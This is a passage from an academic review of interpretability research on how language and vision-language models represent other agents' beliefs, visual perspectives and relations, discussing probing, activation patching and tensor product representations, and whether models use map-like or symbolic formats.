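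They recorded the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, at the last token of the input. For each head, they trained probes to predict whether a statement was correct from the protagonist's perspective and whether it was correct from the perspective of an observer who sees everything. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards accurately predicted correctness from the protagonist's perspective, while probes on heads in the first layers did not. The outputs of one head in layer 28 formed four separate clusters, one for each combination of true or false belief and correct or incorrect statement.

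These labels do not isolate beliefs, because an input could be labelled incorrect for having the wrong perspective or for drawing the wrong conclusion from the right one. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting either problem, and the direction it finds may represent something like "this statement doesn't fit" rather than what the protagonist believes. Li, Liu and colleagues improved the model's answers by shifting the heads with the most accurate probes along the probes' directions, but shifting a model towards "correct" could improve its answers without changing its representation of anyone's belief.

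The baseline for the probes was 50%, the score for guessing. A classifier trained only on the words would be a stricter baseline. The text spells out what each agent perceives, so such a classifier might do well, as Garg's did for users' age and education. Li, Liu and colleagues also validated the probes on only 37 stories, a quarter of the 148 they set aside for training and validation. With hundreds of heads tested on so few stories, the best head would score well above 50% by luck, although luck would not explain high accuracy in many heads at once.

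In 2024, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling a language model's internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They meant the model's own beliefs, but the standards also suit its representations of other people's beliefs. Probe scores mainly address accuracy. To show uniformity, the same probe should work on beliefs about different things, such as keys, drinks and people. The representation also has to affect what the model does to meet the standard of use.

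### Tracking a belief through one story

Prakash and colleagues studied how a model answers questions about beliefs. Their main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model may then have to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

The explanation depends on how attention works. A later token has a query vector q and each earlier token has a key vector k. The weight that an attention head gives to the earlier token is proportional to

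exp(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the two vectors. The head then brings forward information from the tokens with large weights. Prakash and colleagues found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The later token holds a *pointer*, an earlier token holds a matching *address*, and beside the address is a *payload*, the information to retrieve. They describe these steps:

1. *Ordering IDs.* The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
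2. *Binding lookback.* The token "coffee" receives copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup, which serve as its address. Its payload is its own ID, "second drink". The question about Carla and the cup provides matching pointers, so the last token of the prompt retrieves "second drink".
3. *Answer lookback.* "Second drink" now acts as a pointer back to the token "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself.

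A model processes a story before it receives the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it therefore helps to store addresses alongside facts that might matter later, instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

The best evidence comes from patching the last token. Imagine a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with something else. The same question now has the answer "tea", which is the first drink in its story. If the last token holds the word "tea", copying its activation into the original run should change the answer from "coffee" to "tea". If it holds only the pointer "first drink", the answer should become "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and the right answer in neither. Both results occurred, at different layers:

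| Activations replaced | Layers | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 34–52 | "Coffee" to "beer" |
| Last token | After 56 | "Coffee" to "tea" |
| The two drinks' tokens, with their order exchanged | 33–38 | "Coffee" to "beer" |
| Character and object tokens, with the drinks' tokens held fixed | 20–34 | "Coffee" to "beer" |

The model therefore seems to replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56. Each test used 80 cases, and the switch to "tea" occurred in all of them.

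Other stories include a sentence about whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can observe Carla, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "coffee". If he cannot, it is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a *visibility ID* at this sentence, and that later tokens use it to retrieve information about the observed character. To test this, they patched in activations from a story where Bob could observe Carla. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but making both did, as expected if a pointer in one set of tokens has to match an address in the other. The lookback may retrieve the observed character's ordering ID, but stories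 with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

This is much more detailed evidence of use than a probe can give, but it covers a narrow kind of belief. The model already answered all 80 cases correctly, and the prompt gave the rules for forming beliefs, including that characters believe only what they do or observe themselves. The stories also contrast knowledge with ignorance, although Prakash and colleagues describe the mechanism as handling false beliefs. Nobody secretly replaces Carla's coffee with tea, so the model never has to track both an outdated belief about the cup and its true contents. Without the sentences about visibility, the model could answer what Carla believes the cup contains by finding what she put in it.

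### Linked records and maps of belief

The mechanism resembles a set of linked records more than a map. Each record joins a character, an object and a drink, and the model finds the right record by matching the character and object. Placing two items on a map also fixes the relation between them, whereas the record for Bob's beer determines nothing about the record for Carla's coffee. The ordering IDs follow the order in which the story mentions things, so a bottle mentioned first is "first" wherever it stands in the restaurant. With only two items of each kind, one also cannot tell whether "first" and "second" are positions on a scale or just two labels.

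The evidence against a map is that retrieval works by matching labels and doesn't use distance or direction. The subject matter of the stories doesn't rule one out. A map could show what a bottle contains by placing the beer inside it, and could show that Bob has no view about the cup by leaving out an icon.

But the stories include no questions about distance or direction, and records can contain maps. If Carla had a false belief about the layout of the kitchen, the model might represent that belief in coordinates and use a lookback only to identify whose belief it was.

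### What others see and how it looks to them

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective taking. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see an object, and Level 2 is judging how it looks from where they are. If a 6 lies on the table between two people facing each other, both can see it, but it looks like a 9 to one of them. Children can make Level 1 judgements at a younger age than Level 2 judgements.

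Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested Level 2 perspective-taking in 103 vision–language models with 1 to 90 billion parameters. Each picture in their test, FlipSet, shows a card with a short string such as "81" printed on it and a toy monkey on the far side. The model must choose what the monkey sees from four options: the string rotated by 180° ("18"), which counts as correct; the string as it appears in the picture ("81"); a similar-looking distractor; and an unrelated string. Each model answered 336 questions, covering 28 strings with the choices in 12 different orders.

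The models averaged 9.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 33.9%. About 76% of all answers gave the string as it appears from the camera. The abstract describes this figure as a share of errors, but the results section reports it as a share of all answers. As a share of errors it would be about 83%. Random errors would have been spread more evenly, so the models are clearly biased toward the camera's view.

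To find out why, Wang and colleagues tested 24 of the models on two simpler tasks using the same pictures. The models averaged 90.4% on a question about visibility and 26.1% on rotating the string without reference to the monkey, compared with 10.3% on the full task. Wang and colleagues multiplied each model's scores on the two simpler tasks to predict its score on the full one, and 22 of the 24 scored below the prediction. They infer that models have both abilities but cannot combine them. This is plausible for a few models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 100% on visibility and 50.5% on rotation but only 33.9% on the full task. On average, though, the models were barely better than chance at rotation, which means that many had little rotation ability to combine with visibility.

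The answers FlipSet counts as correct may also be wrong. The paper describes the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing its back. From there the monkey would see a blank card, or a mirror image if the print showed through. It would see the string rotated by 180° only if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera. For the letter "d", the mirror image is "b", but FlipSet counts "p" as correct. The low scores are therefore an unreliable measure of Level 2 ability, though the preference for the camera's view is still striking.

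### Between shared and opposite viewpoints

Testing intermediate viewpoints can better distinguish a spatial calculation from a simple rule. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pictures of a person seen from above, facing any direction, with a number or letter on the floor nearby. An arrow showed which way the person was looking.

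If a network had coordinates for the scene, it could work out which side of the person the symbol was on. Let the symbol be dx to the right of the person in the picture and dy above, and let θ be the direction the person faces, measured anticlockwise from the right of the picture. Then

s = dy cos θ − dx sin θ

is positive if the symbol is on the person's left and negative if it is on their right. When the person faces up the picture, as the viewer does, s is −dx, so left in the picture is left for the person. When the person faces down, s is dx, so left and right swap. When the person faces sideways, s depends only on dy, so left and right in the picture no longer matter. A model that either keeps or swaps left and right should therefore do well when the viewpoints are the same or opposite and badly in between. A model that calculates s should do equally well at every angle.

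The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the angle between the person's viewpoint and the viewer's:

| Question and model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which symbol the person sees, GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| Which symbol the person sees, o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| Symbol on the left or right, GPT-4o | 78 | 59 | 44 | 19 |
| Symbol on the left or right, o3 | 61 | 56 | 50 | 66 |
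| Which symbol is on a given side, o3 | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |

GPT-4o-mini mostly answers from the viewer's position, so its errors increase with the angle. The accuracy of o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, recovers somewhat at opposite viewpoints. Prunty and colleagues infer from this that these models rely on mirroring rules rather than mentally rotating the scene. The formula supports that interpretation, although o3's scores for left and right vary so little that a modest, general unreliability would explain them almost as well.

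In a second task, a director stands on the far side of a set of shelves and asks for an object. Some compartments have backs that hide their contents from the director, so the model should ignore those objects. The accuracy of o3 fell from 97% to 37% when hidden objects also matched the request, and from 85% to 77% when the director's left and right were reversed. Knowing which objects the director can see requires only Level 1, so o3's main difficulty here was using that knowledge to choose an object. A simple question about visibility would not reveal this difficulty. The results were similar when a text diagram replaced the picture, which suggests that poor vision is not the whole explanation.

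The four models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The method remains useful because a better mirroring rule could explain a rise in accuracy at 180° alone, but would less easily explain equal accuracy at all angles.

### Signals for another's orientation

These experiments test only a model's answers. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, also examined units inside LLaVA-1.5-13B. On their own test of left and right, the model answered every question correctly when a figure in the picture roughly shared the camera's viewpoint, and every question incorrectly otherwise.

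Leonard and Murray extended the model's vocabulary with tokens for the positions of the figure's shoulders and hips and the direction of its body, and trained the model to use them. Accuracy on the opposed viewpoints rose from 0% to between 95% and 100%, depending on how they obtained the body positions. Another set of tokens, for the positions and orientations of objects, raised accuracy to 80% and also helped with animals and chairs. Scores on the main test move in steps of ten percentage points, so each condition probably had only about ten items.

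Leonard and Murray argue that models need a dedicated set of spatial tokens to overcome the bias fully, but their control doesn't entirely support this. When they gave the model the same body information in ordinary words, it reached 85% on the opposed viewpoints, and on photographs it did slightly better than the models with special tokens. Most of the improvement seems to come from having the information and practice in using it.

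The original model already contained many units that were more active for opposed viewpoints than for shared ones, or the reverse, and the retrained model generally had more of them. Their activity changed gradually as the figure turned. Leonard and Murray interpret these units as precursors of allocentric reasoning. A simpler explanation is that pictures of a figure at similar angles look alike. Testing a network with random weights, as Luo and colleagues did for spatially tuned units, would help rule this out.

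Even if the units represent the figure's orientation, that is not enough to represent its viewpoint, because the model still has to combine orientation with the object's position to compute s. The original model evidently failed to combine them, since it gave the camera's answer every time. The spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues found in related models also describe positions in the picture, which is the camera's frame. LLaVA may therefore contain the information needed for another viewpoint without using it, but the comparison of unit activity includes no intervention that would show which units affect the answer.

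### Testing for the limits of mindmapping

On Boyle's account, a mindmapping network should handle false beliefs about location better than beliefs about identity or generalities. The prediction for negation is disputed.

The closest evidence comes from *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 48 open-weight language models 22 sets of questions about mental states. They labelled each set by the abilities it tests, such as reasoning about desires, emotions or percepts, and compared how well statistical models using different labels predicted accuracy. The "percepts" label added the most predictive power. It covers false-belief tasks about an object's location, as Boyle's prediction would require, but also tasks about the properties of agents. The sets also differ in wording and difficulty, and the label's predictive power alone doesn't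 show that the language models were more accurate on the tasks it covers. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed the comparison to see which aspects of social reasoning matter, so it doesn't test for mindmapping.

A direct test would use matched stories that differ only in what the outdated or mistaken belief is about. Linked records, like those in the story of Bob and Carla, have limits of their own, so the test has to separate them from maps as well:

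| Robin's mistaken belief | Can a basic map express it? | Can linked records express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the drawer | Yes | Yes |
| The ball, which could be anywhere, is red | No, because the ball has no place on the map | Yes, by linking the ball to "red" |
| Nila and Cleo are two different people | Yes, with two icons, but it cannot express the later discovery that they are one | Yes, but the discovery needs a link for "same person" |
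| The key is not in the drawer | Disputed | Only with a mark for "not" |
| Every key in the building is brass | No, unless Robin has a place for each key | Not with separate records for individual keys |

Failure on identity or generalities would therefore not be enough to show that a network uses a map. The most useful test is Boyle's example of a ball with no known location. A network that used linked records should handle it as easily as the example of the key in the drawer, while a mindmapper should fail.

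Each story would also need a question about the facts. A model might fail on "every key is brass" because it reasons poorly about "every", whoever holds the belief. If it can answer the factual question but not the one about Robin's belief, and this gap is larger than it is for beliefs about location, the problem is more likely to be how it represents beliefs.

Familiarity could produce the same pattern. Stories about someone who looks for an object in the wrong place are common in psychology textbooks, and a model's training data may include many of them. The model could then do best on false beliefs about location because it was trained on more examples of them. Comparing questions about a ball in a known box with questions about a ball in no known place reduces this problem, since both are about colour and neither is a standard example.

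## Testing whether a model stores coordinates or separate relations

A model's correct answer about a relation that its prompt never stated doesn't show how the model stored the relations that were stated. It may have stored them as separate links and combined them when it reached the question, or it may have given each object a position as it read.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested this difference directly in 11 open-weight models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relation that followed from them. There were 14 settings in four families:

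- *Family trees*: mothers and daughters, and ancestors and descendants.
- *Ordering*: company rank, age, height, speed, exact differences in age, east and west, north and south, and ahead and behind.
- *Signed interactions*: genes that activate or repress each other, and neurons that excite or inhibit each other.
- *Equivalence*: propositions that are equivalent or incompatible, and variables that are equal or unequal.

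Three of the settings are spatial, but each uses only one dimension. In most settings, the larger models answered reliably without worked examples, and they did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names.

### Names and roles

Because the question comes after the statements, the model can use them to answer it only through the activations at their tokens. Qin and colleagues recorded these activations for several prompts, combined parts of them into a "mosaic", and had the model answer questions from the mosaic. The parts were usually rows, each containing one token's activations at every layer. They ran 50 trials per condition with new names each time, and most of the detailed results come from Gemma-3-27B.

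The first experiment tested how a model stores a single relation. The model might attach the relation to a person as an attribute, so that the row for "Beth" holds something like "has mother Alice", or it might represent the relations without names and separately bind each name to a role in them. The researchers replaced the row for the first "Beth" with the row for "Eve" from a donor prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". Eve should still have Daisy as her mother if the rows held attributes, but should take Beth's role and become Alice's daughter if they held names bound to roles.

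The model answered as if Alice were Eve's mother. It also answered as if Carol were Eve's daughter, although the second sentence still began with "Beth". A remembered string of words would not explain the answer about Carol, because the string would now be "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which contains nothing about Eve's children. The model had apparently already recorded that the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second were the same person. When asked to name Alice's daughter, it split its probability between "Beth" and "Eve", as expected if both names now belonged to one role.

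In two further mosaics, swapping information about where the names stood in the text had almost no effect on the answers. But each replacement kept its place in the order of mention, so the roles could still be "first person mentioned", "second person mentioned" and so on, like the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about beliefs.

The second experiment tested whether a row is simply the sum of a name and a role:

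a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s)

Here a(n, s) is the row for name n in role s, which Qin and colleagues call a symbol. If the equation holds, moving from one role to another should change everyone's row by the same vector. They estimated this role-swap vector from two donor prompts that put the same person, Daisy, first in one and last in the other:

δ = a(Daisy, last) − a(Daisy, first)

The name cancels out, leaving the difference between the roles. They then added δ to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's. The equation predicts that the model will treat Alice and Carol as having swapped places, making Carol the grandmother. This happened in family trees and most other settings. The two equivalence settings cannot test the prediction, because swapping the first and last items leaves their relations unchanged.

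All the exceptions were in the ordering family, and the three that Qin and colleagues cite are the three spatial settings. Qin and colleagues suggest that the tokens after each name hold copies of its role, and that the edit left these copies in place. This may be right, but the evidence for the equation is still weakest where the relations are spatial.

Even where the equation holds, the model could be using either format. On a map, φ_sym(s) could be a location, and the sum would then describe an icon placed at that location. The spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues used to steer vision–language models come from a similar subtraction. Success with unfamiliar names is also compatible with either format, since a map works the same way whatever its icons are called.

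### Links or accumulated coordinates

The third experiment compared two explanations of how a model infers the relation between the first and last people. Qin and colleagues call them retrospective and prospective composition. In retrospective composition, the model stores each stated relation as a link in a graph and follows the links when it reaches a question. In prospective composition, it combines the relations as it reads, giving each new person a location based on all the relations so far. This resembles path integration, with statements in place of movements.

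The control prompt was again "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and the donor was "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol". The second sentences are identical, so any difference between their activations must come from the first sentences. The researchers copied the donor's activations for "has daughter Carol" in the second sentence into the control.

If these rows hold only the link between Beth and Carol, the mosaic should give the same answers as the control, in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If they hold Carol's accumulated location, the mosaic should give the same answers as the donor, in which Carol is Alice's sister. The answers generally matched the control, and similar patterns appeared across models and settings. Qin and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on a graph-like representation.

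How much each setting can reveal depends on what the donor implies:

| Setting | Implied by the control | Implied by the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Family tree | Carol is Alice's granddaughter | Carol is Alice's sister |
| Exact age differences | Carol is two years younger than Alice | Carol is the same age as Alice |
| Gene network | The first gene activates the third | The first gene represses the third |
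| East and west | The third place is west of the first | Nothing definite |

In the east–west setting, the donor's first place is west of the second and the second is east of the third, so the first and third could be in either order. Qin and colleagues report that models don't reliably answer "Unknown" to such questions. If a model guesses "west" for the donor too, both explanations predict the same answer for the mosaic. The other two spatial settings have the same problem. Exact age differences are a better test because they have a definite scale and the donor has a definite answer. The researchers don't list that setting among the exceptions.

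The clearest exceptions occurred in family trees when the researchers swapped the control and the donor. Carol was then Alice's sister in the control and her granddaughter in the donor. Gemma-3-27B followed the donor on two of the four questions they show, as the coordinate explanation predicts, but followed the control on another, although the mosaic was the same. Llama-3.1-70B also shifted towards the donor on one question before the swap.

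The patch disrupted the model's answer to whether Beth was Carol's mother. Accumulated locations explain this better than a copy of the donor's first link, "Alice has daughter Beth". If we count generations from Alice, with parents at +1 and children at −1, the control puts Beth at +1 and the donor puts Carol at −2. Carol is then three generations below Beth and cannot be her daughter. If the donor's rows had contained only a copy of the first link, the model should still have answered correctly, since both prompts include the fact that Beth was Carol's mother.

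Qin and colleagues also plotted Llama-3.1-70B's activations, which depended on both relations at the second "daughter" token but mainly on the most recent relation at "Carol". The model may therefore hold both kinds of information, and it is unclear why a model would use one for some questions and the other for the rest.

The main result is less decisive because the donor's rows end at "Carol", so the full stop after her name still comes from the control. In a later experiment, the researchers found that models look up roles both at names and at the tokens immediately after them. If the full stop held Carol's accumulated location from the control, the model could give the control's answer even if it used coordinates. Replacing the full stop's row as well would remove this possibility.

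### A test on a plane

A two-dimensional layout would avoid indefinite answers. The following example is an illustration, not one of Qin and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose B is one metre east of A in the control and one metre west of A in the donor, and C is one metre north of B in both. The method requires C to come last, so the control could read "A is one metre west of B. B is one metre south of C", and the donor would change only "west" to "east".

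With A at (0, 0), the control puts B at (1, 0) and C at (1, 1), while the donor puts B at (−1, 0) and C at (−1, 1). The researcher then replaces the control's activations for C, the second relation and the final full stop with the donor's. If the model stores separate links, it should place C north-east of A, because it combines the control's "east" with "north". If it stores accumulated coordinates, it should place C north-west of A, because C keeps its position from the donor.

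Asking where C is relative to B would also show whether the donor's rows held a copy of its first link:

| What the model uses | C relative to A | C relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate links | North-east | North |
| Accumulated coordinates | North-west | North-west |
| Separate links, with the first one copied from the donor | North-west | North |

B is at (1, 0) and C is at (−1, 1), so the coordinates also place C north-west of B. Both prompts state that C is directly north of B, so if the model contradicted this after the exchange, its answer would be hard to explain with links alone. The researcher would first have to check that the model answers both ordinary prompts correctly.

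### A false memory in one direction

The last experiment examined how models get from names to roles and back. In attention, keys determine where information is retrieved from, and values hold the information itself. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model might use the name "Beth" to look up her role, find her mother's role from it, and then look up the name for that role. Qin and colleagues therefore expected some key-value pairs to have a name in the key and a role in the value, and others to have the reverse.

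The researchers erased names from selected keys and values by replacing those keys and values with averages over 100 prompts with different names. The models still answered well when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but not when this arrangement was reversed. This fits the proposed order, in which names are looked up first and retrieved last. In Gemma-3-27B, performance did not begin to fall substantially until names remained in only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total. These were sufficient but not necessary, since at some stages the other keys and values could also support the answers.

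The researchers then replaced the values that supplied Alice's name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, so its two answers did not fit in one consistent family tree.

This does not count against a map, because the edit changed the connection between a role and a name and left the relations among the roles alone. An atlas could fail in the same way. Its index gives each town's location, and a label at that location gives the town's name. If someone pasted the wrong label over a town, the index would still lead readers to the right place, but anyone who started from a neighbouring town would read the wrong name. Moving an icon on a map changes its relations in both directions, so an edit would count against a map only if it made the lamp east of the desk without making the desk west of the lamp.

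The false memory also worked in both directions for yes-or-no questions. After the researchers edited the keys that linked Alice's name to her role, the model answered "yes" both when asked whether Beth's mother was Daisy and when asked whether Daisy's daughter was Beth. It could answer such questions by comparing roles, without retrieving a name. Qin and colleagues cite exceptions for these edits, including east–west and north–south, perhaps because other keys and values held copies of the same information.

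### Graphs, tables and grids

Qin and colleagues compare their models to a classical symbol processor, a system that applies rules to structured arrangements of symbols, and describe the comparison as approximate. They also call what they found a cognitive map, meaning a reusable structure of relations to which a model can attach new names. Such a structure doesn't need coordinates.

A graph of this kind is similar to the subway maps that Velázquez Coccia allows, though it is not a scaled map. A link such as "Alice, has daughter, Beth" resembles a simple sentence, but the graph is not obviously a set of sentences. The prompts included no generalisations and no statements inside other statements, so the experiments don't show that the models' format has the recursion that Camp associates with propositions.

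*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) provides more evidence that models represent graphs. It tested models on prompts in which each item was linked to the next in a graph. Copying the final token's activations from one prompt into another made the model favour neighbours in the first prompt's graph. This worked even for links that never appeared in the second prompt, but only from about layer 26 onward. Steering with a single direction was much less effective for individual links. By those later layers, however, the copied activations may already contain just the predicted neighbours, and not the graph the model used to derive them.

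Even a grid in activation space may have nothing to do with places. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave models texts that stated several facts about several people or things. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They looked for directions in the activations of the place names that predicted two numbers, the order in which the text introduced the person and the order in which it introduced the relation. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, two directions arranged the place names in a grid:

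| | First relation (origin) | Second relation (home) |
|---|---|---|
| First person (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

The plot alone is weak evidence, because the regression could produce the grid, as it does with one-hot codes. Dai and colleagues' interventions are more convincing. When they moved a place name's activation across the grid, the model's preference for that name as an answer was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Raising the relation number by one in the question made the next relation's answer more likely. Changes along random directions had little or no effect.

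The model relies on this grid, but the grid's axes represent order of mention. Perm is next to Berlin because both are second relations, regardless of where the cities are. If a text described a room row by row, a table like this could line up with the floor plan, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a spatial map. Describing the same room in several orders would distinguish such a table from a spatial map.

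### The case for symbolic formats

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue more broadly that networks use structured symbols. They start from the problem of representing an arrangement in a single vector. If a network simply adds vectors for "lamp", "desk", "east" and "west", a room with the lamp in the east and the desk in the west gets the same total as a room with the two swapped. Qin and colleagues can describe names and roles with plain addition only because each name has its own row.

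A tensor product representation solves the problem by multiplying each item by its role before adding. Its general form is

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for an item, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W and b convert the total into an activation. For example, let "lamp" and "east" both be (1, 0), and let "desk" and "west" both be (0, 1). The lamp in the east and the desk in the west then produce a 2×2 table with ones in the top-left and bottom-right corners. Exchanging the objects puts the ones in the other two corners, so the arrangements remain distinct.

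McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of seven language models and of small networks trained on lists of letters. Their most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the varying part of each prompt with the formula's output. With roles chosen to suit each task, average accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

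They also edited the activations by subtracting one item–role pair and adding another. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they moved "polite" to the economists, and the model answered as though the sentence had described the economists, not the tourists, as polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only the moved word's own tokens worked much less well for changes of role, so the model seems to spread information about structure over several tokens. This makes it more plausible that leftover copies caused the spatial exceptions in the role-swap experiment.

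The result is strong evidence for reusable combinations of items and roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose the possible roles themselves. They point out that a successful formula may contain more structure than the network does, so they don't claim to have identified which roles a network uses. The tasks were also ones people normally describe with symbols, and none involved the layout of a place.

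*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed symbolic proposal for how other minds are represented. It suggests that a theory of mind is like a small programming language designed for one purpose, and that understanding a social situation is like writing a program in that language. The paper's example language, memo, has terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A program can describe any number of agents and what each thinks about the others' thoughts. A fixed causal diagram, with one box for a belief and another for a desire, cannot expand to cover more agents or more layers of thoughts about thoughts. A basic map also cannot easily express that Alice knows what Bob wants.

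The proposal also weakens Boyle's answer that a restricted vocabulary would be an ad hoc explanation of a creature's limits. Programmers restrict languages to a particular domain because a smaller language can be faster and less prone to error there. Chandra and colleagues propose describing children's theories of mind in the same way, and suggest that a three-year-old's theory might have no way to express false beliefs. A mind's language could therefore be limited for reasons other than imitating a map.

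However, Chandra and colleagues describe cognition at an abstract level and do not report searching for this language inside a network, which they regard as a separate question. Their proposal therefore gives researchers a format to look for, but no evidence that networks use it.

### How a defender of maps could reply

A defender of maps could accept much of this evidence and still argue that some of the symbols have spatial content. In a tensor product representation, the roles could be places. If the role vector for the point (x, y) were p + xu + yv, with the same p, u and v for every object, the roles would form a map. The tensor product would still describe how objects are bound to places, so finding one in a model would not rule out a map-like format for the places.

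The links could also be spatial. A link might store the label "east" or a displacement such as (1, 0), meaning one metre east. A model that stored displacements could add (1, 0) and (0, 1) when it reached the question and find that C is north-east of A. It would pass the test for stored links without ever placing all three objects in one set of coordinates, yet its arithmetic would match the geometry of the room. Changing a link from one metre to three could help distinguish a displacement from a label if the questions depended on distance.

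Defenders of the view that models store coordinates can also point to position codes that can be steered, such as the spatial IDs in vision–language models. Their evidence from text is weaker. An and colleagues found that removing spatial features had an effect, while removing features unrelated to space had a negligible one. But their patching can't show whether the patched activations held an accumulated position or just the altered step, because either would have shifted the model's answers.

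The benefit of storing coordinates also depends on the size of the problem. With three objects and two stated relations, only one relation is left to infer, so a model gains little by working out coordinates in advance. In a chain of ten objects, a model that follows links one at a time needs nine steps to relate the two ends, while a model with coordinates needs one subtraction. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and written reasoning may help because both provide more capacity for searching the graph. They add that a model may restructure its representation as it reasons. It could begin with links and end with coordinates, so the mosaic test would need repeating on activations from while the model writes out its reasoning.
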